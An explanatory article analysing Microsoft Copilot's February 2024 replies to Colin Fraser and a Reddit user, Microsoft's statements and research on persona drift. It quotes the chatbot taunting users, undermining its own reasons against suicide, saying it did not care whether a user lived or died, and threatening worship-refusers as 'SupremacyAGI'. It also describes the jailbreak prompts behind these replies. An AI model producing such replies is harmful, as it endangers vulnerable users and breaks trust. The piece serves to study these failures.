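# Copilot's self-harm replies to Colin Fraser and Microsoft's response, February 2024

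## What did Copilot say to Colin Fraser and to the Reddit user?

Copilot is Microsoft's consumer chatbot, which uses a language model to reply to users' messages (prompts). In the last week of February 2024, several people posted conversations in which Copilot had mocked or threatened them. Bloomberg brought two of these to a wide readership on 28 February in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024). The data scientist Colin Fraser asked Copilot whether he should "end it all", and it told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested that he might not. A Reddit user told Copilot that emojis would cause them extreme pain. Copilot used emojis anyway and said it did not care whether the user lived or died.

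Microsoft blamed prompts designed to bypass its safety systems, but Fraser denied using any trick. Which account is more accurate depends largely on what Fraser and the Reddit user typed and in what order, which the press reported imprecisely.

### From Bing Chat to Copilot

The chatbot began as Bing Chat, an addition to Microsoft's search engine, about a year before the February 2024 conversations. On 15 November 2023, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2023) announced that Bing Chat would "now simply become Copilot", with general release on 1 December. Microsoft also uses the name for other products, including assistants for Office and customer service, but the February 2024 conversations took place in the general chatbot.

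Within days of Copilot's launch as Bing Chat in February 2023, early users were getting long, personal and sometimes hostile replies from a character that called itself "Sydney", Microsoft's code name for the product. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists the reports day by day, including Kevin Roose's in *The New York Times* on 16 February. On 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and fifty per day, a turn being one question and its reply. Microsoft explained in its notice, *The new Bing & Edge*, that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model".

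### Who Colin Fraser is

Fraser lived in Vancouver and worked as a data scientist at Meta. In his spare time he looks for chatbots' mistakes and posts them on X. He also writes essays on how language models work. In the best known, he argues that ChatGPT is a fictional character.

Fraser described his method in a later interview with the newsletter writer Ben, in *How to outwit generative AI*. In his early tests, he altered one detail of a famous riddle so that the answer changed. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three closed doors, the host opens another, and the contestant does better by switching. Fraser made the doors transparent, so the contestant could see the prize from the start, but GPT-3 still almost always advised switching. In a test closer to the Copilot conversation, he told a version of ChatGPT that the actor Ben Affleck was sending him messages through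 films. The model suggested rituals for checking whether this was true and eventually agreed with him.

So Fraser will pretend to have a problem to see how a chatbot responds. The fear of emojis he described to Copilot looks like a similar test, though neither Bloomberg nor Gizmodo quoted him on whether it was.

Fraser told Ben that people often assume his examples are fakes, but said he was "not in the business of doing that". There is little reason to doubt these screenshots. Microsoft looked into the reports and disputed how users had obtained the replies, but did not deny that Copilot had produced them.

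### Fraser's conversation

The fullest account is Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*, which appeared on 4 March 2024. Its writer went through the whole conversation, which Fraser had made available. Copilot was then running on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, and it gave six replies. (The limit of a year earlier would have stopped it at five.)

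Fraser opened by asking Copilot not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks. Copilot agreed, then used emojis in all six replies. In one, it called his phobia "hilarious", claimed to be "a human prankster" who had been trolling him all along, and asked whether he was angry or amused. Gizmodo judged that Copilot had been "unhinged from the start of the conversation", before the question about suicide.

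The same writer found two things Fraser did odd. He sent one message with more than two dozen questions on a range of topics, which looked like a deliberate attempt to confuse the chatbot. He also wrote as if Copilot had already told him that it considered itself the Joker, the Batman villain, though he had never asked it about the character. Gizmodo's headline attributes the idea to Copilot, but its article suggests that Fraser introduced the Joker and Copilot went along.

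Other replies implied that Copilot often lied and had a hidden agenda. It listed ways it could oppose him, such as giving him false information, insulting him or hacking into his devices. These replies read like answers to questions, and some may come from the reply to the long list, but Gizmodo did not say which questions they answered.

In the exchange that made the news, Fraser asked Copilot whether he should "just end it all". The reply began with "No" and said that he had much to live for and to offer, that he was a valuable person who deserved happiness, and that he was a human being, followed by a smiling emoji. The next paragraph opened with "Or maybe I'm wrong", reversed the same points one by one, including "Maybe you don't have anything to live for", and ended with a devil emoji.

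Copilot withdrew every reason it had given for the "No" in its first sentence, but it did not withdraw the "No" itself, so it never explicitly told Fraser to kill himself. That distinction matters little to anyone who takes such a reply seriously, but headlines about Copilot suggesting self-harm are based on an inference from the withdrawn reasons.

Davalos and Bass described the reply as ending with the devil emoji, but Gizmodo's longer quotation continues for another paragraph. In it, Copilot told Fraser that it could say anything it wanted and that he had no way of knowing whether it was honest. It said it could be "caring, or uncaring, or anything else," depending on what it wanted him to think. In this context, the cruel lines seem less like a judgment of Fraser and more like a taunting demonstration that Copilot could say anything, though that would probably not comfort a person at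 risk.

The order of the conversation is only partly known. The emoji request came first, and the reversal directly followed the reassurance, but Gizmodo did not report which of the six replies they belonged to. It is also unclear whether the two dozen questions and the Joker remark were in one message or two, or whether either came before the question about ending it all. The last paragraph of the reply mentions "the emojis I add" and dwells on honesty. Both subjects came up elsewhere in the conversation, which may suggest that the reply came late, but the same themes could also have started there and carried forward.

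In their Bloomberg report, Davalos and Bass described Fraser simply asking a chatbot whether he should end it all. They did not mention the emoji request, the list of questions or the Joker, so readers had no reason to wonder about them.

### The Reddit post

The second conversation appeared on the ChatGPT subreddit, in a post whose title begins "Was messing around with this prompt". The user told Copilot that they had "a very severe form of PTSD" and that seeing an emoji would cause "extreme trauma and seizures". They told Copilot not to use any emojis and said that doing so would be ableist. They added, "If I see 3 emojis, I will perish", and told Copilot that if it used one by mistake, it should make sure it did not reach three.

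The user's request itself contained four emojis, even though the user claimed that three could be fatal. Together with the title, this makes it very likely that the user made up the condition for the prompt.

Copilot began politely, expressing sympathy and promising not to use emojis. It then apologised for using one by accident and ended the apology with an emoji. It apologised twice more, each time with another emoji, before noting that the count had reached three and begging the user not to die. The next line was "Just kidding." After that, Copilot described itself as an AI companion without emotions, wrote "I don't care if you live or die," and said it did not care about the user's PTSD either.

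Copilot's reply to the Reddit user continued well past the lines that newspapers quoted. Copilot called itself unstoppable and the user weak and disposable. It called the user its friend, its pet, its toy and its slave, asked whether the user loved it, wrote "Say yes" five times and "Or else" five times, and finished with a row of ghosts. Fraser had several turns in which to steer his conversation, but the Reddit user sent only one message, and Copilot went from sympathy to threats in a single reply.

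Davalos and Bass were careful to describe the user as "claiming to suffer from PTSD". They asked the user for comment but received no answer before publication, so the prompt is the only evidence for the diagnosis. But they gave "extreme pain" as the user's reason for the request and left out the seizures, the three-emoji rule and the title of the post, details that make the prompt look like a game.

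Digital Trends' *Take this as a threat* described hundreds of comments under a post on the same subreddit, with different versions of Copilot's replies to the emoji prompt, and its reporter got similar replies. Fraser's opening request resembles this prompt so closely, down to the medical reason, that he had probably seen some version of it, though this is a guess from the wording.

### When the posts and reports appeared

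Sources give two dates for Fraser's post. The copy embedded in a ZeroHedge article, *Microsoft OpenAI Chatbot Suggests Suicide, Other 'Bizarre, Harmful' Responses* (Durden, 2024), is stamped Tuesday, 27 February 2024, while the polling site Tellwut dates the post to Monday, the day before. Both could be right, because Monday evening in Vancouver is already Tuesday in Universal Time. In his caption, Fraser called it "incredibly reckless and irresponsible" of Microsoft to offer Copilot to everyone in the world.

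The Reddit post was up by the morning of 28 February, when Daily Dot quoted from it. Bloomberg's report followed, and *Fortune* carried it that afternoon. The report included a third exchange, in which Copilot accused a user of lying and wrote, "Please, don't contact me again", but did not indicate what that user had typed.

A different prompt circulating at about the same time led Copilot to play a being named SupremacyAGI and demand worship. Okemwa covered that persona for the site Windows Central. The emoji prompt on Reddit does not include that name, and Daily Dot treated the PTSD exchange as separate from the threats it had just quoted.

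### How two users became one

Fraser and the Reddit user both began by asking Copilot to avoid emojis for health reasons, and Bloomberg had described them in the same paragraph. Some later coverage confused the two. In the headline of TweakTown's *Microsoft responds its AI telling a user with PTSD*, Copilot tells a user with PTSD that suicide is an option. In a line below the headline, it tells that same user that "maybe you don't have anything to live for". Copilot wrote those words to Fraser, who had mentioned panic attacks, not PTSD. The body of the article distinguishes between the two people.

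The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public register of AI incidents. Its entry dated 1 March, *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024), consists of a summary and an assessment, both labelled "AI generated". The summary lists the dismissal of a user's PTSD, the suggestion of self-harm and the Joker together, and the assessment refers to harmful messages to "a vulnerable user". The assessment concludes that Copilot's output led directly to psychological harm and therefore classes the case as an incident.

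Neither Bloomberg nor Gizmodo reported that either user had come to harm. Fraser, who asked about suicide, was a practised tester of chatbots. The Reddit user, who mentioned PTSD, never asked about suicide and described themselves in the post's title as messing around. The merged version combines the two into one traumatised person whom a chatbot nudges towards suicide.

Some retellings also portrayed Fraser as distressed. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Tells User 'Maybe You Don't Have Anything to Live'*, he "expressed feelings of hopelessness" before he put his question. Gizmodo, which had the full conversation, mentioned no such feelings. On 5 March, RTTNews' *Microsoft Copilot Criticized Over Insensitive Responses* (2024) correctly counted two users, one on X and one on Reddit, but it took both prompts at face value and described users who were considering suicide and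 living with PTSD.

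## Why did the replies turn from reassurance to cruelty?

Microsoft blamed the prompts and promised stronger filters, but it published no technical explanation for why Copilot threatened a user it had just comforted. Every explanation is therefore an inference, and most of the evidence comes from later experiments on other models.

The company had been more open about the failures of 2023. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, told Willison that users could derail Bing Chat by writing "super-rude or strange statements" for several turns. The model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next line instead of replying, so its rudeness was partly an imitation of the user's. This explanation does not fit the Reddit conversation, in which the user sent a single, polite message. Fraser's list of two dozen questions might have confused the model in a similar way, but Copilot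 had already broken its promise about emojis in its first reply.

### One token at a time

A chatbot writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's message and what it has already written, and gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model cannot delete a token, so if the software picks a bad one, the model can only continue from there.

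In his 2025 interview with Ben, Fraser explained that developers train a model by showing it text with the end cut off, and the model learns to predict what is missing. This prediction has a right answer because somebody wrote the original text. When a person types "hello" to a finished chatbot, no text is missing, so there is, as Fraser put it, "not a correct next token". The model still produces an ending, using a very complicated function of the last several thousand words.

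Fraser said that a model trained only to predict text produces roughly an average of its training data, which can be false, offensive or just weird. Companies then tune it with examples of what they want it to say and ratings of its replies. He described the result as a balance between the most likely next words, based on the whole history of text, and the words the model predicts raters will like, and that prediction can be wrong. He also pointed out that a model gives different answers to the same question, so a screenshot shows only one of the possible replies to a prompt.

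Tuning also gives the model a character to play. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how an untuned model learns to imitate the author of whatever text it receives, and how developers then train it to play a friendly assistant by default, known as the assistant persona. If the model writes something the assistant would not say, that line becomes part of the text it continues from, which makes another such line more likely. The model can then slide into a different character, which is called persona drift.

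### How the Reddit reply could have turned

Copilot promised to avoid emojis, as a helpful assistant would, and then used one. It often used emojis anyway, and the user's request contained four. The people who rated replies during tuning may also have liked friendly ones with emojis, though that is a guess.

The ban may have made a slip more likely. Gizmodo mentioned the comparison with telling a person not to think of an elephant, and researchers have since tested the idea on forbidden words. According to *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. The results in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) are more mixed. When a model broke such a ban, naming the word had raised its probability in just over a quarter of cases. In about 40% of cases, the ban had lowered the probability, but not enough to prevent the word from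 appearing.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for forbidden concepts in models' internal states and did not consistently find a rebound. A concept the prompt banned left a weaker trace than one it merely mentioned, but a much stronger trace than one it left out. None of these results concerns emojis in Copilot, but they make an early slip unsurprising.

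Once Copilot had used an emoji, its reply contradicted itself, and a kind speaker would apologise. But Copilot's apology ended with another emoji, which called for another apology. By the third emoji, it was hard to believe that the speaker was kind. Someone who begs a person not to die while repeating the emojis that are supposed to kill them sounds like they are teasing. "Just kidding" made sense of the earlier failures by presenting them as a joke.

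That line also changed who seemed to be speaking. The text now read as if it came from someone who thought it was funny to pretend to kill a sick person, and such a person might say "I don't care if you live or die." A return to sympathy would have fit that speaker less well. The insults that followed became short and repetitive, and each repetition made the next one easier to predict.

Copilot's reply to Fraser can be read the same way. Copilot broke its promise by using a smiling emoji just before the reversal. If it had claimed to be a prankster by then, the conversation contained a cruel speaker before Fraser asked about ending it all.

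### Evidence that a model's own words steer it

All this assumes that what a model has just written affects what it writes next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested that assumption on 22 open-weight models. Each conversation contained two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the model's first answer, with "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and measured how much the odds of a "Yes" to the second question changed. The two versions differed by only that one token, so it must have caused any change.

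Armstrong ran 3,600 such pairs of questions and traced most of the effect to one pattern of internal activity in each model. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. But a first "Yes" did not always make a second more likely. In one small model, changing only the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) reversed how the model's internal circuit responded to its first answer. So Copilot's instructions could have strengthened or weakened any tendency to stay in a cruel character.

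Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that they make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, and that making models larger does not fix this. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 models failed attempts to read. Performance on eight reasoning tasks fell by 10–20%, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. These findings concern reasoning errors, so applying them to tone is an extrapolation.

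*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes behavior closer to Copilot's apologies. Its researchers put models under pressure over several turns and scored the frustration in their replies. The average score for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or more, which the researchers counted as high negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some models are evidently much more prone to this growing frustration than others.

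Repeated emoji mistakes alone do not explain why Copilot's replies turned cruel. In 2025, users found that ChatGPT also went into a loop of mistakes, but without turning cruel, when they asked for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, from heise online, describes the chatbot stringing together horses, unicorns and sea creatures as it tried to produce one.

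### The Digital Trends test

Jacob Roach of Digital Trends tried the emoji prompt on Copilot itself at least 20 times, in several wordings, using Creative mode, an informal setting in which Copilot used a lot of emojis. Copilot sometimes mistakenly ended its first paragraph with an emoji, and Roach reported that the reply got worse from there each time. When it used no emoji, Copilot answered normally, then ended the conversation and prompted Roach for a new topic.

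Copilot handled requests about punctuation much better, and did "surprisingly well" when Roach asked it to avoid commas or to answer only in exclamation points. It mentioned help for people with PTSD in only one of the chats.

The harm described in the prompt also seemed to matter. When Roach said only that emojis caused "great distress", Copilot still used them but became more apologetic, and its reply was less dark. Roach guessed that serious subjects such as PTSD and seizures were pushing the model towards worse replies.

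This was a reporter's trial, with no controls and no published count of good and bad endings. It shows that people other than the original posters could get such replies, and that similar prompts could end well or badly. It also supports the order of events in the Reddit reply, where the emoji came before the cruelty. But it cannot show how often this happened to ordinary users, or even to Roach.

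It also cannot show that the emoji caused the turn. Whatever made Copilot use an emoji on a particular attempt, such as a more playful opening, might have made it turn cruel anyway. Because Copilot ended the conversations that went well, nobody could see whether they would have gone wrong later. A proper test would add an emoji to the first paragraph in half of the attempts and leave it out of the rest, much as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No", but Copilot's users could not edit its replies.

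### Persona drift in other models

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Roach's guess about serious subjects. The researchers measured persona drift inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters and recorded its internal activity as it answered questions. They then used the difference between the average for those characters and the model's activity when it answered as itself to define a scale, the Assistant Axis, for how close a reply is to the usual helpful persona. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, while ghosts and bards were far from it. In two of the models, the trickster was also far from it, and that character is similar to the "human prankster" Copilot claimed to be.

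The researchers then had other AI models play the users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI's own nature, even though the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. Messages in which a user disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on itself tended to cause drift. Fraser and the Reddit user both opened by saying they had a medical problem, which may or may not have been true.

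Coding may protect against persona drift less than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found persona drift in long coding sessions. Some models drifted a lot and others little, and neither the maker nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted how much a model drifted.

A model that leaves the assistant persona does not necessarily become cruel. Lu and colleagues gave models a role, asked an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, yet the demons gave more harmful answers. Drift from that persona might explain why Copilot stopped acting as a helpful assistant, while the joke about the user's death would help explain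 why it became nasty.

In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was cautious at first but later claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like this user. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama approved, telling them they were leaving behind "the pain, the suffering, and the heartache". Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts by agreeing with the user more and more warmly. Copilot instead taunted Fraser, which is a different kind of failure even if it is just as dangerous to someone at risk.

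From their case studies, Lu and colleagues identified three routes to drift: a deliberate jailbreak, slow escalation by the user over a long conversation, and a conversation that goes wrong on its own because of its subject. Microsoft attributed the Copilot replies to deliberate attacks, while Fraser's denial suggests that the conversation went wrong on its own.

The researchers also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which pushes the model's internal activity back up whenever it falls below a set minimum on the Assistant Axis. They tested it on persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character willing to do harm. The best settings for Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the Llama conversation with the cap in place, the model recognised the user's suicidal remarks as signs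 of serious distress. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that drift contributed to the harmful replies.

The comparison with Copilot has limits. Lu and colleagues needed access to the models' internals, so they could not test GPT-4 Turbo or any other leading commercial model. They used simulated users and gave the models no system prompt in the main conversations. They also tracked drift from one turn to the next by averaging each reply into a single measurement, which would hide a reversal within one reply like Copilot's.

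Drift can also be sudden. In the conversations studied, a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its position a turn earlier. One message about PTSD and seizures could therefore have moved Copilot a long way at once. But the Reddit user's message alone cannot explain why the first paragraph of the reply was kind and the later ones were cruel, because the only text added between them was Copilot's own.

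## What did Microsoft say and change?

Microsoft made two statements about Copilot's hostile replies, both public by the afternoon of 28 February 2024. It made the first in response to questions about a prompt that neither Fraser nor the Reddit user had typed. It sent the second to Bloomberg, and Gizmodo later received the same text.

### The statement to Futurism

The technology site Futurism had asked Microsoft about SupremacyAGI, a Copilot persona. The Daily Dot's *I can unleash my army of cyborgs* reports that users created it by telling Copilot that the law required all humans to worship it and call it SupremacyAGI. Copilot played along. It let one user who preferred its old name use that name "as long as you respect my authority". When the user refused to worship it, Copilot invoked a "Supremacy Act of 2024" and threatened them with an "army of drones, robots, and cyborgs".

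TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it* reproduces Microsoft's emailed response. "This is an exploit, not a feature," a spokesperson wrote, adding that Microsoft had "implemented additional precautions" and was investigating. TweakTown drew attention to the word "exploit". In software, an exploit uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend, so the word implies both that the user was to blame and that Copilot had a flaw.

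The Daily Dot quoted this answer after describing both the SupremacyAGI threats and the PTSD exchange, so it appears to address both. TweakTown linked it only to SupremacyAGI.

Microsoft may have acted on that prompt quickly. Giant Freakin Robot's *Microsoft AI Has Godlike Alternate Personality According To Users* reported that Copilot, when asked about SupremacyAGI, now dismissed its earlier answers as a "playful exploration". That suggests a patch, but it doesn't show what Microsoft changed or whether the same prompt with a different name would still have worked.

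### The statement to Bloomberg and Gizmodo

The second statement makes four claims in two sentences. The first is that Microsoft had "investigated these reports". Davalos and Bass wrote that the company had looked at examples from social media, but the spokesperson did not say which ones. The investigation must have been short, because The Daily Dot was still quoting Microsoft as investigating on the morning of 28 February, and *Fortune* carried the Bloomberg report less than six hours later. That report opens with Microsoft still looking into the matter, although the statement further down uses the past tense.

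Microsoft also said it had acted to "further strengthen our safety filters" and to help its system "detect and block these types of prompts". It did not specify which types of prompts it meant. It announced no other changes, such as changes to the model or its system prompt.

The third claim is that the behavior was limited to "a small number of prompts", which Microsoft described as "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". This could be true even if many people received hostile replies, because users copied both the emoji prompt and the SupremacyAGI prompt from one another. Those two prompts alone could have produced hundreds of hostile replies.

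Microsoft also said that people would not experience replies like these "when using the service as intended". Whether that was true depends on what Microsoft counted as intended use.

Microsoft's quoted statement does not name Fraser, and the accusation against him comes from reporters' summaries. Davalos and Bass wrote that, according to Microsoft, users "had deliberately tried to fool Copilot", and called the technique "prompt injections", a term that does not appear in the statement. Gizmodo went further and wrote that Microsoft had accused Fraser of trying to manipulate the chatbot, which he had denied doing when he spoke to Bloomberg. It then quoted the same two sentences from Microsoft. Microsoft may have told either outlet more than it printed, but "intentionally crafted" is the closest its quoted words come to accusing anyone.

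Later coverage repeated the summary but left out the statement. Gizmodo's *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, a story from the business site Quartz, says Microsoft accused "the data scientist" of manipulation. It also dates the conversation to March instead of February.

### What a safety filter can and cannot do

A safety filter and a system prompt work at different stages. In Copilot's current process, as described in a note by Microsoft (2026), several classifiers first check the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the system prompt. Classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. If the prompt passes, a language model reads the same material and writes a reply. Other classifiers check the reply for harmful content.

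The arrangement in early 2024 was broadly similar. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published that May, describes filters that block harmful prompts and replies, and a system prompt that guided Copilot to use a helpful tone and cite its sources. In the version of the filters that Microsoft sells to other companies, classifiers estimate how severe the content is, and the customer chooses the severity at which blocking starts.

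A system prompt changes how likely different replies are, but it cannot rule any of them out. A filter can block a message completely, but it doesn't change what the model will write in response to a message that gets through.

If Microsoft trained a filter to recognise the emoji prompt, anyone who pasted that prompt into Copilot would get a refusal. But someone would eventually find another small request that Copilot would agree to but could not follow. A filter can often recognise wording it has never seen, but if it missed the new request, the model would be just as likely to give hostile replies as before. Retraining the model or rewriting the system prompt could change its replies to prompts that nobody at Microsoft had thought of, though it might also make ordinary replies worse.

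A filter on replies depends less on guessing what users will type than a filter on prompts does, because it could catch a sentence like "I don't care if you live or die" whatever the prompt was. Microsoft's phrase "safety filters" could include reply filters, but the spokesperson mentioned only detecting and blocking prompts.

If Copilot blocks a message from someone sincerely asking whether to end it all, that person needs more than an error message. Microsoft says Copilot now uses classifiers to detect signs that a user may be suicidal, then stops the conversation and provides crisis resources, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States. Fraser's question might well trigger this response today before the model generates any text. Microsoft does not say when it added the feature, so we can't tell from this whether it was part of the company's response in February 2024.

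### Was Prompt Shields the fix?

On 28 March 2024, a month after the Copilot reports, Microsoft announced a set of safety tools for developers who build chatbots on Azure, its cloud service. One was Prompt Shields, which checks text for attacks before the model receives it. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* divides these attacks into direct and indirect. In a direct attack, or jailbreak, the user types the attack, for example by telling the model that it is now "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). In an indirect attack, someone hides instructions in a website, email or document that the chatbot will read. Microsoft calls both prompt injection, although strictly the term means untrusted text that hijacks an application by mixing with its developer's instructions.

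Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer of responsible AI, told Bloomberg that the new defences spot suspicious inputs and block them in real time. Davalos (2024), in *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, gave asking a question multiple times and describing a role-play as signs of an attack. People also do both innocently, since they repeat a question when the first answer was no good and ask chatbots to play characters for fun.

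Bird called jailbreaks "an inherent weakness of the model technology" and said "you can't rely on the model alone". This is a reasonable argument for filters, and it also means Microsoft expected the underlying model to remain vulnerable.

Davalos mentioned the February incidents as background, to explain why Microsoft wanted to increase trust in its products. No source shows that Prompt Shields was Microsoft's fix for the Copilot replies, and Microsoft's announcement does not mention the replies.

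The dates also make it unlikely that Prompt Shields was the change. Microsoft said on 28 February that it had already acted. Prompt Shields' jailbreak detector was older than the incident, with Microsoft dating its release to November 2023 in the announcement and to October in the transparency report. The new part dealt with indirect attacks, so it would not have helped against prompts that users typed themselves. Microsoft could have updated the older detector with the February prompts and applied it to Copilot, since it says that Azure also supports its own copilots, but that is a guess.

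It is not even clear that the detector would have recognised the prompts. In the transparency report, Microsoft lists four kinds of jailbreak that it covers:

- telling the application to ignore or change its rules
- pasting in a made-up conversation to confuse the model
- asking the application to play a persona without limits, or treating it as having emotions, thoughts or opinions
- disguising a request with a cipher or some other encoding

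The SupremacyAGI prompt fits the third description well, so either the detector was not protecting Copilot in February or it missed a fairly obvious example. The emoji prompt is a request that Copilot leave something out, and it does not clearly fit any of the four descriptions.

### The same words about Copilot Designer

Microsoft soon used very similar language about another product. On 6 March, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and the company's board about Copilot Designer, an image generator that uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quoted one of the letters, in which Jones wrote that the tool could add harmful content "despite a benign request from the user". For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman.

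Microsoft first thanked Jones for testing its technology and said it had recommended its internal reporting channels. By 8 March, it had blocked prompts including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that a spokesperson told CNBC Microsoft was adding controls to "further strengthen our safety filters and mitigate misuse of the system".

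The phrase about strengthening filters also appears word for word in the Copilot statement. The reference to misuse doesn't fit Jones's letter as well, because typing "car accident" into an image generator isn't misuse. The February statement could still have been accurate about Copilot. But Microsoft evidently referred to misuse even when the complaint was about ordinary requests, so the reference alone is weak evidence that the company had found any.

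The Designer changes also show that blocking particular prompts can be both too strict and too loose. A Windows Central writer typed "automobile accident" and got a refusal, then asked "can you generate an image of an automobile accident" and got several pictures. The tool also refused to draw "a pro choice person" and warned that it sometimes blocked safe content by mistake.

Microsoft's stronger filters may still have made Copilot safer. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT users did not get the same harmful images from DALL-E, because OpenAI had put different protections around the model. If Jones was right, the software around a model greatly affects how safe it is to use.

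### What Microsoft did not publish

Microsoft's *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers*, an undated post about Copilot and Designer, attributes harmful use to "a small subset of people" and describes filters and testing in general terms. It gives no account of the February replies. The 2024 transparency report does not mention them either, though it explains at length how Microsoft finds, measures and manages the risks of its AI products. The Quartz story about that report adds only the accusation and Fraser's denial. Four things are missing from all of these and from the two statements:

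- Microsoft did not identify the prompts it examined. Secrecy would have done little to stop copycats, since the emoji prompt was already on Reddit and Fraser's conversation was on X.
- It did not say how often Copilot gave such replies. The company says that it monitors how people use its products for signs of misuse, so it could probably have searched for known prompts and counted the results.
- It did not explain the cause. In particular, it did not say whether a filter had checked the reply "Maybe you don't have anything to live for" and let it through, or whether no filter had checked it.
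- It did not publish a test of the fix, such as how Copilot answered the same prompts before and after the change.

Microsoft published a test of this kind for Designer, but no such test for Copilot's threats or its reply to Fraser. The transparency report describes how NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, tried to make Designer illustrate false stories about politics and elections. Of the 275 images Designer produced, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its prompt blocking, filters and system prompt, reran the prompts that had caused problems, and reported a figure of 3.6%. Because the second test reused old prompts, it could not show how Designer would handle new ones.

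## Were the prompts "intentionally crafted" to bypass safety systems?

Microsoft's phrase makes one claim about what the users wanted and another about how their prompts worked. Someone can hope for a strange reply without typing anything that gets around a safeguard. Microsoft also said that people using Copilot as intended would not see such replies, which depends on whether a sincere user could have typed something similar. The answers differ for Fraser and the Reddit user, but Microsoft's statement did not distinguish between them.

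### Did the users want a strange reply?

The Reddit user almost certainly crafted the prompt to bypass Copilot's safety systems. The post's title indicates this, as does the prompt itself, which forbids emojis on pain of death but contains four of them. Jacob Roach, who tried the same prompt for Digital Trends, admitted to a similar motive. He called it "a form of prompt engineering", wrote that he and many of the Reddit users were "trying to break Copilot", and thought that a normal user shouldn't come across such replies. His view is close to Microsoft's, though he was otherwise critical of the chatbot.

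Fraser told Davalos and Bass that there "wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about how he had got the reply. The remark they quoted was about his method, and in it he did not claim that he had been in distress or had expected a good answer.

Fraser's record suggests he was looking for a failure. When Ben asked how he comes up with tasks that chatbots fail, he credited "a pretty good intuition about what they are going to be bad at". The long list of questions and the remark about the Joker are the best evidence for Microsoft's side, and they are hard to reconcile with his denial if he was talking about the whole conversation. He may have meant only the question about ending it all, the part Davalos and Bass described.

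But a tester can want a bad answer without bypassing a safety system to get it. In another test he described to Ben, Fraser asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, for the starting line-up in each NBA team's most recent game. It was right for about nine of the 30 teams. One player was listed as starting for two teams, with the explanation that he was on loan, although NBA teams don't loan players. Fraser expected trouble and picked the task because it requires a model to get many facts right at once, but he bypassed nothing by asking about basketball.

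Safety testers also have to pretend. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots handle suicide and self-harm, using messages that licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote for 718 fictional users in distress. A model's failure on this test could hardly be excused because the users were invented.

Copilot had access only to users' text, not their motives. The same text in the same order would have produced the same range of replies for a prankster and for a person in danger. But users' motives do affect how often Copilot receives such text. If only people trying to break the chatbot write this way, few vulnerable people would have seen the replies. This is probably the most reasonable version of Microsoft's defence.

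### Did the prompts evade a safeguard?

Davalos and Bass included an example of evasion from Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against machine learning systems. A chatbot will probably refuse to explain how to build a bomb from everyday materials. But if the user disguises the request by asking for "a captivating scene" in which the hero secretly collects those materials, the chatbot might give away the recipe in the story.

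Neither of the February conversations fits this pattern well. Fraser asked whether he should end it all, in words that any self-harm filter ought to detect. The Reddit user wrote just as openly about PTSD, seizures and dying. Neither is known to have asked for abuse, openly or in disguise, and both asked Copilot to be more considerate by leaving out emojis. The cruel lines in the replies were also in ordinary English, so any filters Microsoft had for such content failed to catch them even though nobody had disguised them.

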